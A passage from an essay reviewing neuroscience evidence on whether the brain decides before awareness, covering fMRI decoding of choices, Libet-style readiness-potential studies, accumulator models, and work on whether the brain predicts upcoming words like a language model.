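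Activity patterns in the frontopolar cortex and around the precuneus, a region further back on the brain's inner surface, predicted the choice up to 7 seconds before the reported decision time. Because the fMRI signal lags behind neural activity, that activity may have started as much as 10 seconds before the reported time. The predictions were about 60% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. They relied on the fine pattern of activity across voxels, and comparing average activity before left and right presses did not reveal the difference.

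The choice could be decoded from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, only after the decision, with accuracy reaching 75% four to six seconds after the reported decision time. The Psychologist reported that activity in a neighbouring region, the supplementary motor area, predicted up to five seconds ahead when people would press. So the early signals for which button people would press and when they would press it came from different parts of the brain.

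### What 60% accuracy means

A choice between two equally likely buttons contains one bit of information. Log loss, the measure used to train language models, shows how much of that bit the scan supplies. A predictor that gives a probability of 0.6 to the decoder's answer loses 0.74 bits on the 60% of choices where the decoder is right and 1.32 bits on the other 40%. Its average loss is 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing:

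$$1-\left(0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6}+0.4\log_2\frac{1}{0.4}\right)\approx 0.03$$

The scan therefore supplies about 3% of the information needed to determine the choice. It would take at least 35 signals this weak, with independent errors, to determine it completely.

Even 0.03 bits is probably too high for a single press. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, point out that the published accuracies are for averages over a run. The decoder labelled a pattern estimated from all of a run's left presses or all of its right presses, about five of each. Averaging reduces noise, so if the noise in each press is independent, 60% accuracy on averages of five corresponds to about 54.5% on single presses, or 0.006 bits. This estimate is rough, but it rules out the popular idea that a scientist can watch one person's scan and know which button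 they will press.

Low accuracy can also come from imprecise measurement, even when the brain has already settled the choice. By the time decoding from the motor cortex reached 75% accuracy, the participant had already pressed the button, yet the decoder still mislabelled a quarter of the patterns. The 0.03 bits is the amount of information about the choice that fMRI could extract from the frontopolar cortex, which may be much less than the brain had fixed by then.

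### Later experiments

Bode and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment with a much stronger magnet (7 tesla), which let them shrink the voxels to 1 millimetre. They scanned only the front of the brain, so they couldn't check the result for the precuneus. They tested 12 people and analysed data from 11. The earliest successful predictions came 7.5 seconds before the reported decision time. Accuracy peaked just before that time at 57%, or about 0.014 bits of information, which is a smaller effect than in 2008. The best region was again in the frontopolar cortex, but on the left side instead of the right, so the replication is looser than the abstract suggests.

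They also asked participants what they had been thinking about between presses. Participants mentioned the letters, a girlfriend and holidays, but nobody mentioned the decisions. They also rated how often they had decided early and then waited to press, and the average was 0.9 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). These answers count against deliberate planning, although people gave them from memory after the scan.

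In 2013 Soon, Anna Hanxi He, Stefan Bode and Haynes asked participants to choose between adding and subtracting two numbers in their heads, instead of between buttons. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, a critical commentary by Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), gives the prediction accuracy as 60% again, up to 4 seconds before the reported decision. The signals came from the middle of the frontopolar cortex and from the precuneus. Neither adding nor subtracting is tied to a particular hand, so the early signal can't just be preparation to move a particular finger.

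| Experiment | Choice | Participants analysed | Earliest prediction before reported decision | Accuracy | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Left or right button | 12 | 7 s | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 2011 | Left or right button | 11 | 7.5 s | 57% | 0.01 bits |
| 2013 | Add or subtract | 17 | 4 s | 60% | 0.03 bits |

All three experiments are small and come from Haynes's group. In 2019 a different group, Roger Koenig-Robert and Joel Pearson, reported that they could decode up to 11 seconds in advance which of two images a person would choose to imagine. They suggested that image-like activity arises spontaneously in the brain and influences which image the person chooses.

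### A habit of switching sides

The main statistical criticism is that a decoder could reach 60% without any early sign of the coming choice. People who try to choose at random switch between the options too often, on about 60% of trials instead of 50%. Suppose a participant has this habit but really does make each choice at the last moment. Over 100 trials, with equal numbers of left and right presses, the choices come out like this:

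| Previous press | Next press left | Next press right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 20 | 30 |
| Right | 30 | 20 |

Suppose the brain retains some trace of the previous press. The researchers label the activity before each choice with the press that followed. Most of the patterns labelled "right" contain the trace of a left press, so the classifier learns to predict "right" whenever it detects that trace. It is correct on 60 of the 100 trials, even though nothing in the brain represents the coming choice at the moment of prediction.

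Lages and Jaworska tested how well a person's previous choices predict the next one, without using brain data. They gave the button task to 20 students in Glasgow and trained the same type of classifier using only each student's preceding press. It predicted the next press with 61.6% accuracy among the 12 students who met the 2008 study's requirement for balanced choices. In a second experiment, in which participants chose whether to add or subtract, it reached 64.1%.

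Accuracy depended heavily on which participants were selected. When Lages and Jaworska included every student whose data the classifier could use, accuracy on the button task fell to 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance. A person who tends to switch buttons usually splits their presses more evenly between the two than coin tosses would. Selecting people for balanced totals can therefore favour people whose switching makes their choices predictable.

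Haynes's group then published the participants' actual choices. In Allefeld and colleagues' analysis, the previous choice predicted the next with 64% accuracy in the 2008 data and 62% in the 2013 data. The 2008 participants switched on 64.7% of trials and the 2013 participants on 59.5%. Their choices were still close to random, with an entropy of about 0.95 bits per trial, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. But that 0.05-bit difference is more information than the scans provided, and a participant's previous choice predicted the next one at least as well as brain activity did.

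This shows that a trace of the previous press could explain the results, but not that it does. Lages and Jaworska say that their findings are not enough to dismiss the brain data. The 2008 researchers had already checked for carry-over, and Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) list the results in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*. Accuracy rose with time since the previous press, whereas a fading trace should make it fall. The predictive regions also carried no detectable information about a choice into the following trial. A further check compared the lengths of runs of identical choices with those expected from coin tosses, but it was weak because it missed the switching habit.

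Lages and Jaworska answer the timing argument by noting that participants set their own pace, so the gaps between presses vary and short gaps are common. When researchers line up trials by the moment of decision, leftover activity from the trials with short gaps could collect in the seconds before it. This is less plausible when the gaps are long. In the 2011 experiment the average gap was almost 30 seconds, and the predictive signal began about 15 seconds after the previous trial had ended, by which time most of the blood-flow response to a press has faded.

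Arithmetic counts against the trace explanation too. Suppose the scan identifies the previous press with accuracy $q$, and people switch on 64.7% of trials. A decoder that relies on the trace alone then predicts the next press with accuracy

$$0.647\,q+0.353\,(1-q)$$

Reaching 60% requires $q$ to be about 0.84, and working with run averages gives a similar figure. A decoder would have to identify the previous trial's press many seconds later more accurately than it identified a press from the motor cortex shortly after the finger moved.

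Soon and colleagues tested whether the signal was a trace of the previous choice. They took the activity recorded before each choice and trained the decoder to identify the previous choice instead of the coming one. If the signal were a trace, accuracy should have gone up. But the decoder did not identify the previous choice better than chance from any region in either the 2008 or the 2013 data, and its accuracy for the coming choice was significantly higher. With only 12 and 17 participants, the test could have missed a weak trace, but it is unlikely to have missed one that was readable 84% of the time.

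The critics also suggested that the decoder may have detected an intention to repeat or switch buttons. If somebody presses right 20 times out of 32, a right press is more likely than a left press to repeat the one before. A signal for "repeat" would then be more common before right presses, and a signal for "switch" before left presses, even if the researchers gave the decoder equal numbers of left and right trials. But the 12 participants in 2008 were on average less than 4 percentage points away from an even split, so even a perfect reading of "repeat" or "switch" would predict the button with only about 55% accuracy. And for anyone who remembers the last press, an early intention to switch would amount to an early choice of button.

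Lages and colleagues recommend training and testing separate decoders on the trials that follow a left press and the trials that follow a right press. The previous press is the same throughout each set, so a decoder can't use it to predict the current one. Shifting the labels by one trial controls for less, particularly since Allefeld and colleagues found that most participants' choices depended on the last two presses. Earlier trials may therefore still contribute a little, but the direct trace that the critics proposed is a poor explanation for the whole effect.

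### A decision, a bias or a trace

If the early signal is more than a trace, it could mean that the brain has already decided. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes the 2008 and 2013 results this way, saying that an unconscious process has "decided" while the person still feels free to choose. The signal could also reflect a slight bias towards one button, which makes the person somewhat more likely to choose it later. The version of the objection in which the brain commits in advance requires a finished decision, because a person with only a bias towards the left button can still press the right one.

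Accuracy alone can't distinguish a finished decision from a bias. Let $r$ be the accuracy with which the scan reads the brain's early state, and $f$ the probability that the final choice agrees with that state. The decoder is right when both hold or when both fail, so its accuracy is

$$rf+(1-r)(1-f)$$

If the decision is finished, $f$ is 1. The other experiments give some idea of $r$ because they include cases where the choice was definitely settled. Decoding from the motor cortex after a press was 75% accurate. In a 2007 study by Haynes and others, eight people consciously chose to add or subtract, then held that intention in mind during a delay. Lages and Jaworska report that decoders identified the intention with 71% accuracy from one part of the prefrontal cortex and 61% from the left frontopolar cortex.

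| Accuracy at reading a settled choice ($r$) | Where the figure comes from | How often the final choice must follow the early state to give 60% ($f$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | A perfect scanner | 60% |
| 75% | Motor cortex after the press | 70% |
| 71% | Prefrontal cortex, conscious intention | 74% |
| 61% | Left frontopolar cortex, conscious intention | 95% |

If frontopolar patterns are as easy to decode as those in the motor cortex, people went against the early state about three times in ten. If they are as hard to decode as in the last row, the choice was almost settled seven seconds ahead. The table is only illustrative, because the figures come from different people and tasks, and the habit of switching may have inflated some of them. But it shows that 60% accuracy neither establishes an early decision nor refutes one, as critics sometimes assume it does.

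The change in prediction accuracy over time fits a bias somewhat better than a completed decision. In the 2011 data, accuracy rose as the decision approached, and the activity patterns at successive moments became more alike. Bode and colleagues suggest that the pattern drifts slowly towards a threshold, and that the person becomes aware of a decision when the pattern reaches it. On this account, the state seven seconds beforehand is an early point in a process whose outcome is not yet settled. If the decision were already complete by then, the later rise in accuracy would need another explanation.

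Electrical recordings also give little support to the idea that early brain activity reflects a finished decision. Jeay Bizot (2023) had participants wait until the last possible moment before deciding, and could not predict which option they would pick until very close to the movement. But scalp electrodes might easily miss a fine pattern deep in the frontopolar cortex, so this doesn't contradict the fMRI results.

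The most direct test would be to detect the early signal and see whether the person can still choose the other button. In the announcement of their 2008 study, carried by Medical Xpress (2008), Haynes's team wrote that they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision and still had to investigate whether a person can reverse a prepared one. Bode and colleagues add that their study can't show whether frontopolar activity causes the choice or only accompanies another process that does.

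A bias and a trace of earlier trials can also overlap. Soon and colleagues accept that brain activity before one choice must develop somehow from the activity before it. Bode and colleagues allow that an unnoticed urge to respond in a regular way might contribute to the early patterns. If having pressed left makes a person slightly more inclined to press right, the memory of that press influences the next choice, perhaps without the person noticing, but this is much less surprising than a hidden decision.

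A weak bias still supports part of the argument that words come too late, because people's written accounts would leave out whatever tilted the choice without their noticing. But the missing part would be small. If the final choice follows an early lean 70% of the time, as in the second row of the table, knowing the lean perfectly would provide only about 0.12 of the one bit in the choice. The rest would depend on whatever happens later.

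The early signal may not be unconscious. Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, argue that awareness of an intention builds up gradually, and that people asked when they decided report only the point at which the decision became final. The earlier activity could therefore reflect conscious weighing of the options that the method doesn't record. In the 2011 questionnaires, no participant remembered weighing the options, which counts against this explanation. But participants had been told not to think about the decision, and a faint inclination towards one button is easy to forget by the end of ten runs.

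## Electrical recordings and the timing of the decision to move

fMRI is too slow to show exactly when a decision happens, so researchers who study the timing of decisions mostly use EEG. Most EEG experiments concern when a person will move, not which option they will choose, and the early signal begins between half a second and about two seconds before the movement. These experiments matter for the claim that the brain commits in advance because researchers have a detailed theory of how such a signal could arise without early commitment.

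### Libet's clock

In *Time of conscious intention to act*, Libet (1983) reported on five people, each over at least six sessions. They watched a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, waited for one full turn, and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Libet told some of them to let the urge appear on its own, without planning. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

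A review by Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, gives the average times that Libet arrived at for movements without planning:

| Event | Time before movement |
| --- | --- |
| Readiness potential begins | 550 ms |
| Participants' reported time of wanting to move | 200 ms |
| The same time after Libet's correction | 150 ms |

The correction comes from a control task in which participants timed a weak pulse to the hand. Libet concluded that people judge such events to happen about 50 milliseconds earlier than they do. Because the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported decision time, he inferred that the brain can start a voluntary act unconsciously.

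His inference assumes that the readiness potential starts when the brain decides to move, and that the reported time is when the person becomes aware of that decision. If either assumption is wrong, the gap between the two times is weak evidence of when people decide.

Later research has confirmed the gap itself. A 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and others, which Triggiani and colleagues summarise, puts the start of the brain activity at 698 milliseconds before movement and the reported time of the decision at 122 milliseconds before it. The first figure comes from only six published studies, and the second from 33.

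Libet's participants always made the same movement with the same hand, so the early potential can't contain information about which movement they chose. In 1999, Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer let eight people choose which hand to move and measured the lateralised readiness potential, a difference between the two sides of the brain that shows which hand is about to move. If the start of the ordinary readiness potential produced awareness, earlier starts should go with earlier reported times of awareness, but Haggard and Eimer found the reverse. The lateralised potential did roughly follow the reported times, although a repetition in 2013 didn't find this relationship. The lateralised potential appears only about 150 milliseconds before movement, so EEG 's signal for left or right comes far later than the seven-second advance signal in the fMRI experiments.

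### Recordings from single neurons

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 such patients while they did Libet's task. More and more neurons changed their activity over the 1.5 seconds before the reported decision time, but most neurons did not show this change. Of the 760 in the medial frontal lobe, 55 raised their firing rate and 73 lowered it, according to a supplementary table in the paper.

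A decoder using a group of these neurons could predict the coming decision with more than 80% accuracy half a second before the reported time. It worked on single trials, whereas the fMRI decoders needed averages over a whole run to reach 60%. But it predicted that the person was about to decide to move, not which of two things they would do. People can also predict an event well before it is settled. A forecaster who sees a river an inch below its banks and rising will usually be right to predict a flood, even though the rain could still stop.

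Some of the neurons built up their activity gradually within a single trial. Others switched abruptly at a different moment in each trial, so their activity formed a smooth ramp only when trials were averaged. The same problem affects the readiness potential, which is very hard to see in a single trial, so researchers normally line up 40 or more trials by the moment of movement and average them.

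### Random fluctuations and a threshold

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposed that the slow ramp comes largely from this averaging. Participants in Libet's task have to move fairly soon, but have no reason to prefer one moment to another. In the model, the brain raises its motor activity closer to the level that triggers a movement, and random fluctuations determine when it reaches that level.

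The model tracks one quantity, $x$, which starts at zero in each trial. In every short time step $\Delta t$ it changes by

$$\Delta x=(I-kx)\,\Delta t+c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

and the movement begins shortly after $x$ crosses a threshold. $I$ is a constant push called the imperative, which represents the instruction to move before too long. The term $kx$ is a leak, which removes a fixed proportion of $x$ per second. The noise, $\xi$, is a fresh random number at each step, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and $c$ sets its strength. Random steps partly cancel each other, so their typical total grows with the square root of time. This is why the noise term contains $\sqrt{\Delta t}$.

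In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) reuse the model and list its values as $I=0.11$, $k=0.5$ and $c=0.1$, with a threshold of 0.298 and steps of a thousandth of a second. Without noise, $x$ would climb towards $I/k=0.22$ and never reach the threshold. Noise makes $x$ vary around 0.22 with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{2k}=0.1$, ignoring the threshold. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above 0.22, so $x$ eventually crosses it. When $x$ is 0.2, the push exceeds the leak by only 0.01 per second, while the noise typically moves $x$ by about 0.1 in a second, in either direction.

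A coin game shows why averaging backwards from the crossing produces a ramp. A counter starts at 0. Heads adds 1 and tails subtracts 1, except that tails at 0 leaves it at 0. The game ends when the counter reaches 3. The player repeats the game many times, lines up the games by their last toss and averages the counter at each earlier point, leaving out games that had not yet begun:

| Tosses before the end | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
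| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average counter | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average stays near 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 3 over the last three tosses. Every toss was fair, and when the climb began, each game had only a one in eight chance of finishing exactly three tosses later. The average looks as if something had started at that point because the player looks only at stretches that ended at 3, and a counter that moves one step at a time has to pass through 1 and 2 to get there. The counter also reached 1 or 2 at other times and fell back, but those rises came at different points in different games, so they average out.

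The readiness potential arises in the same way in the model. A fluctuation in $x$ shrinks by about 40% per second because of the leak, so an unusually high value tends to follow a second or more of fairly high values. Schurger and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With those parameters, the averaged $x$ closely matched the readiness potential of 14 participants from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before movement ($r^2=0.96$). They attribute the last 150 milliseconds to carrying out the movement.

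On this account, the decision happens when brain activity crosses the threshold, and the start of the ramp marks no particular event. The crossing comes shortly before the movement, at about the time participants reported the urge, on average 152 milliseconds before they moved. Libet's gap of several hundred milliseconds would then be the time from the start of an averaged curve, rather than from a decision, to the reported urge.

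Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction by interrupting people at random moments with a click and telling them to press the button immediately. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, people should respond fastest when the click comes while activity is close to it. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The participants couldn't have known when the click would come, so this voltage was not preparation for responding to it.

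### Late noise or an early draw

The fit to the averaged curve doesn't prove that fluctuations produce it. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly. Researchers infer them from averages over many trials. (Haynes led the group behind the fMRI experiments, but the three say they are not trying to restore the readiness potential's place in the free-will debate.)

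They also object to descriptions of the model as driven by noise alone. In 10,000 simulated trials, the constant push added an average of 0.7 to $x$ before the crossing, more than twice the threshold, while the noise added zero on average. In long trials, the noise mostly pushed $x$ away from the threshold. In 52.7% of the trials, $x$ crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the average was still levelling off, so the model does not require $x$ to reach a plateau before a chance fluctuation carries it across.

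The push matters somewhat less than the 0.7 implies, because the leak removed about 0.4 of the input before the crossing. The push is also identical in every trial, so within the model only the noise can explain why a person waits four seconds on one trial and twelve on the next. Bogler and colleagues accept this. The balance between push and noise is different in a later version from Schurger (2018), *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, which uses noise that changes more slowly. In that version, the push alone would carry $x$ over the threshold after about 2.3 seconds.

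Bogler and colleagues' most serious point is that a model with no noise during the trial fits about as well as one with noise. In this model, the linear ballistic accumulator, the brain draws a random starting level and a random speed at the beginning of each trial, and activity then rises in a straight line to the threshold. These draws fix the moment of movement from the start. The model also reproduces the spread of waiting times, the averaged ramp and the faster responses to clicks. It resembles the writer who tosses a coin before writing a text that a next-token predictor could match word by word. The averaged output looks much the same whether the random draws happen only at the start or continue until the end.

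Other evidence is mixed. In a 2014 experiment, rats waited for a large reward and sometimes gave up early. Activity in some of their neurons predicted how long they would wait, mostly around the start of the trial, which fits an early draw better. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports predicting lever pulls from cortical activity three to five seconds ahead, and finds more structure in the earlier activity than random activity would contain. In people, *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that EEG varies less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approaches, and that this decline is larger than before an instructed action. The accumulator can reproduce this only if we also assume that the noise itself declines.

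Breathing seems to influence when people move. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) describe experiments in which people were more likely to press a key while breathing out, but not when they were responding to something they saw. Because breathing changes every few seconds, it is a plausible source of fluctuations during a trial. In their own search for another source, they had 78 people hold a hand in cold water to dull its sensations, but this changed neither when the participants decided nor when they moved.

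### Cancelling a movement

People can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential starts, so its start does not make the movement inevitable. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and others found that people can cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it would begin. An earlier experiment by Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett put the limit at 130 milliseconds. In Libet's data the potential starts 550 milliseconds before the movement, which leaves at least a third of a second to cancel it.

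This rules out the view that the brain is irreversibly committed once the potential begins. It is weaker evidence about whether the brain has decided by then, because people can reverse decisions. Someone who has decided to cross the road can still stop when a car appears. The accumulator model also allows a decision to be reversed after the threshold is crossed. Schurger and colleagues compare the crossing to tipping the first domino in a row, when someone could still stop the fall by pulling out a later one.

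Libet thought that people could veto a movement between becoming aware of the urge and moving. But if the reported time is accurate, people become aware of the urge at about the point when they can no longer stop. The 200-millisecond limit may be too strict for a veto that isn't prompted by an outside signal, since it includes the time needed to notice and respond to one.

### Asking people while they prepare

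Gavenas and colleagues interrupted people to find out whether the early readiness potential accompanies a feeling of preparing to move. They recruited 24 students and analysed 20, because the other four showed no visible readiness potential. Participants waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On 39% of trials, a tone sounded before they pressed the key, and they had to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to move.

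They said yes after 27% of the tones, no after 40%, and were unsure after 9%. After the remaining 24% they pressed the key anyway, within 200 milliseconds, presumably because it was too late to stop. A clear readiness potential preceded these presses. But in the quarter of a second before the tone, the EEG was the same whether people went on to say yes or no. The data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. People said yes more often the later the tone came, so their answers were not just guesses.

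A 2019 experiment found a readiness potential only when people reported preparing to move. Participants had to press at once if they were already preparing, so the experiment could not distinguish those reports from movements that were too late to stop. Gavenas and colleagues found the same apparent link between the potential and the reports when they combined trials in which their own participants failed to stop with the "yes" trials. The group behind the 2019 experiment later had people answer with the other hand, and the link disappeared.

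The result counts against the idea that the potential begins with a decision people can notice when asked. It doesn't refute the strict form of Libet's claim, in which the brain's early decision is completely hidden from the person. If that were true, the same early potential would still precede both "yes" and "no" answers.

Gavenas and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each combination of a movement model and a rule for answering. The ballistic accumulator always predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" trials that did not appear in the data. The noisy accumulator matched the data if people answered according to whether their activity rose or fell in the 200 milliseconds after the tone, because in that model the next change in activity hardly depends on past activity. This favours late noise over an early draw, but only if people base their answers on the activity behind the potential.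 If they use something else, every model fits the data. Activity over the motor cortex at 12–20 cycles per second did differ slightly between "yes" and "no" trials before the tone, though the evidence for that was mixed. The difference after the tone that the successful model predicts did not appear in the EEG, perhaps because the brain's response to the tone hid it.

People may also have very little to be aware of when they press a key for no reason. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, asked people about their intentions at unpredictable moments while they typed words in a verbal fluency task. Across two experiments with 51 participants, conscious intention emerged more than a second before the action, far earlier than people report when using Libet's clock.

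### Choices that matter

All of these movements except the typing were arbitrary choices. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and others compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, pressing left or right decided which charity would receive $1,000, while in the others both charities received $500 whatever the person pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of block, and participants had to respond as soon as they had decided.

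People took the consequential choices seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on each, compared with 1.0 on the arbitrary ones, and 91% of their consequential choices matched their earlier ratings, compared with 52% of their arbitrary ones. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but in the last half-second before the consequential ones, the voltage did not differ significantly from zero.

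| | Arbitrary | Consequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average response time | 1.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Agreement with the person's own ratings | 52% | 91% |
| Participants with a significant ramp in the last second | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The researchers found no readiness potential before consequential choices, but in the main analysis the statistical evidence for its absence was inconclusive. That evidence became moderate only when they measured the voltage against a baseline shortly before the movement, and five participants did show a ramp. Slower responses don't seem to explain the difference between the two kinds of choice, because it remained when the researchers compared the faster half of participants on consequential choices with the slower half on arbitrary ones.

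The accumulator model can explain this pattern. When a person cares about the outcome, the values of the options drive the decision and random fluctuations matter less, so averaging backwards produces little or no ramp. If the readiness potential were a general sign that the brain has decided unconsciously, it should come before both kinds of choice. Some other unconscious process could still precede the consequential choices, but the readiness potential is not evidence for one. General intelligence mostly involves choices that people have reasons for, which limits what we can learn from Libet's experiment about how human thought differs from token prediction.

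### How reliable the reported time is

Libet's other assumption is that people can say when they became aware of wanting to move. Triggiani and colleagues collect experiments that changed the reported time by altering things that should not affect when a person decides:

| Change | Effect on the reported time |
| --- | --- |
| A pulse of magnetic stimulation to the brain 200 ms after the movement | 16 ms earlier |
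| A video of the person's hand, delayed by 120 ms | 44 ms later |
| Timing movements in an earlier series of trials | about 50 ms later |
| High rather than low susceptibility to hypnosis | about 120 ms later |

The magnetic pulse and the delayed video are a particular problem for Libet because both act after the person has started to move. William Banks and Eve Isham, who ran the video experiment, also marked the button press with a beep, which they secretly delayed by 5 to 60 milliseconds. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided. People apparently infer when they decided partly from when they seem to have moved. They can even report having made decisions they never made. When Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass gave people a late signal to choose whether to go through with a key press, some of the presses that people described as deliberate were probably too fast for them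 to have chosen.

These shifts are mostly tens of milliseconds, too small to explain the average gap of nearly 500 milliseconds between the potential and the reported time. Two other problems could matter more. Watching the clock enlarges the readiness potential, which may make it seem to start too early, and awareness may not begin at a single moment. Matsuhashi and Hallett used tones instead of a clock and told people to cancel the movement if they were already thinking about it when a tone sounded. They found that awareness began 1.42 seconds before the movement, more than a second earlier than clock reports suggest. Gavenas and colleagues warn that this figure is too early if people need time to check whether they are preparing. The readiness potential in Matsuhashi and Hallett's experiment still began before awareness, 2.17 seconds before the movement.

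Other evidence that brain activity comes before awareness doesn't rely on remembered times. In a 2013 experiment by Logan Schneider and others, a computer monitored the EEG and turned on a light when it predicted a movement, and the researchers then asked what the person had been thinking. In about 30% of cases, the person had not been thinking about moving. Roughly 15% of the computer's predictions were false alarms, which leaves about 15% in which the brain seemed to be preparing to move without the person's knowledge. The subtraction is crude, and activity that had drifted close to a threshold would also have triggered the light. But the result supports the modest claim that some of the activity leading to a movement comes before awareness of it, which most defenders of the accumulator model also accept.

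### An urge or a decision

Even if Libet's participants reported the clock time accurately, they might have been timing an urge rather than a decision. They could describe the experience as an urge, a want, an intention or a decision, and they mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". The philosopher Alfred Mele, a co-author of the review by Triggiani and colleagues, distinguishes an urge from a decision. A person can have an urge without acting on it, or have two conflicting wants. In the review's example, a man wants to go to a party in San Diego and to another in San Francisco at the same hour. He settles what he will do when he decides on San Diego, which gives him an intention, and he starts to make travel plans.

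So the brain activity half a second before the movement could be the beginning of an urge, with the decision to act on it coming later. People don't normally think they consciously create their urges, so it would be no surprise if brain activity came before one. The wording of the instructions makes a small difference. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the interval between the reported experience and awareness of the movement was 28 milliseconds longer in experiments that asked about an "urge" than in those that asked about an "intention". This difference is in the direction Mele's distinction would suggest, but it is far too small to account for Libet's gap.

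*The performance of mind* (2026) adds that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began, when they agreed to follow the instructions, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. Recordings by Tyson Aflalo and others (2022) from the parietal cortex of paralysed patients fit this view. The patients tried to make movements at moments they chose themselves. Activity began when a screen told them which movement to make, and then developed over about a second into the signal that triggered it. A computer read this activity and carried out the movements, some of them before the patient reported deciding.

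Mikkel Vinding and others came closest to timing an intention rather than an urge. In 2014 they asked 22 people to form an intention to press a key and then wait for one full turn of the clock, about 2.5 seconds, before pressing it. A signal at the front of the head began 382 milliseconds before the time people reported forming the intention. So a gap like Libet's can appear even when people time an intention and have seconds left to change their minds. But the participants had no reason to form the intention at one moment rather than another, so the experiment doesn't show that the same gap precedes a decision made for reasons.

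## Whether the brain predicts the next word

Some neuroscientists propose that the brain is always predicting the next word, much as a language model does in training. They have tested this mostly by recording brain activity in people listening to stories. If they are right, people, the only systems everyone agrees are generally intelligent, already use something close to next-token prediction, at least for language.

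### Fitting a language model to a brain

The idea that the brain predicts the next word comes from predictive coding (also called predictive processing), a theory of learning from prediction errors. Scott Alexander draws on this theory. Antonello explains in the 2026 commentary *Language Models* that it is popular partly because it matches people's experience of learning from mistakes and partly because artificial neural networks learn in a similar way.

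In language, the theory holds that a listener who has heard the words $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ assigns a probability $P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ to each possible next word, as *Using stochastic language models (SLM) to map lexical, syntactic, and phonological information* sets out. A language model learns to produce the same quantity. Psycholinguists call a word's log loss its surprisal.

To compare a model with a brain, researchers use the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. GloVe, an older method, gives a word the same list wherever it appears. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives it a different list in each context. The researchers play someone a story, record the brain and fit a regression called an encoding model:

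$$\hat y=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x+b$$

Here $\mathbf x$ is a word's embedding and $\hat y$ is the predicted signal at one place in the brain, at a fixed time before or after the word begins. The researchers fit $\mathbf w$ and $b$ on part of the story, then measure the correlation between predicted and real signals on the rest. *How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that dozens of fMRI studies have compared models with brains, most of them with a separate regression for each voxel. A good fit means that the brain signal contains some of the same information as the embedding, though the brain may have computed it in a different way.

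In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others compared 43 language models by this method. They extended Brain-Score, which *LITcoder* (2025) describes as a common framework for ranking networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural responses. The models that best predicted the next word also best fitted the brain recordings, while skill at other language tasks wasn't associated with a better fit. Schrimpf's team took this as a sign that prediction shapes the brain's language system too. But the fit could also arise because a network has to represent grammar and meaning to predict text well, and a brain has to represent them to understand a story, whether or not it predicts anything.

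In 2022, Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and others looked for the brain's predictions of upcoming words. They used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records activity through electrodes on the surface of the brain, while nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers could use a word's embedding to predict brain activity recorded up to two seconds before the word began, and their predictions were better when the word was easy to guess. They concluded that the brain activates a representation of a word before the person hears it.

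In 2023, Charlotte Caucheteux and others studied how far ahead the brain predicts, using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. They found that adding the embeddings of upcoming words to the current word's embedding improved the fit to the recordings. Frontal regions seemed to predict further ahead than regions that handle earlier stages of hearing.

### Reconstructing the past from the next word

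Just before a word begins, the listener is hearing other words. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression given the embedding of "Holmes" can learn the brain's ordinary response to "Sherlock". It will then seem to detect "Holmes" before anyone has said it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues argue in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (*eLife*, 2026) that such links between neighbouring words could produce both of Goldstein's findings. A trace of the previous button press raises a similar problem in the choice experiments.

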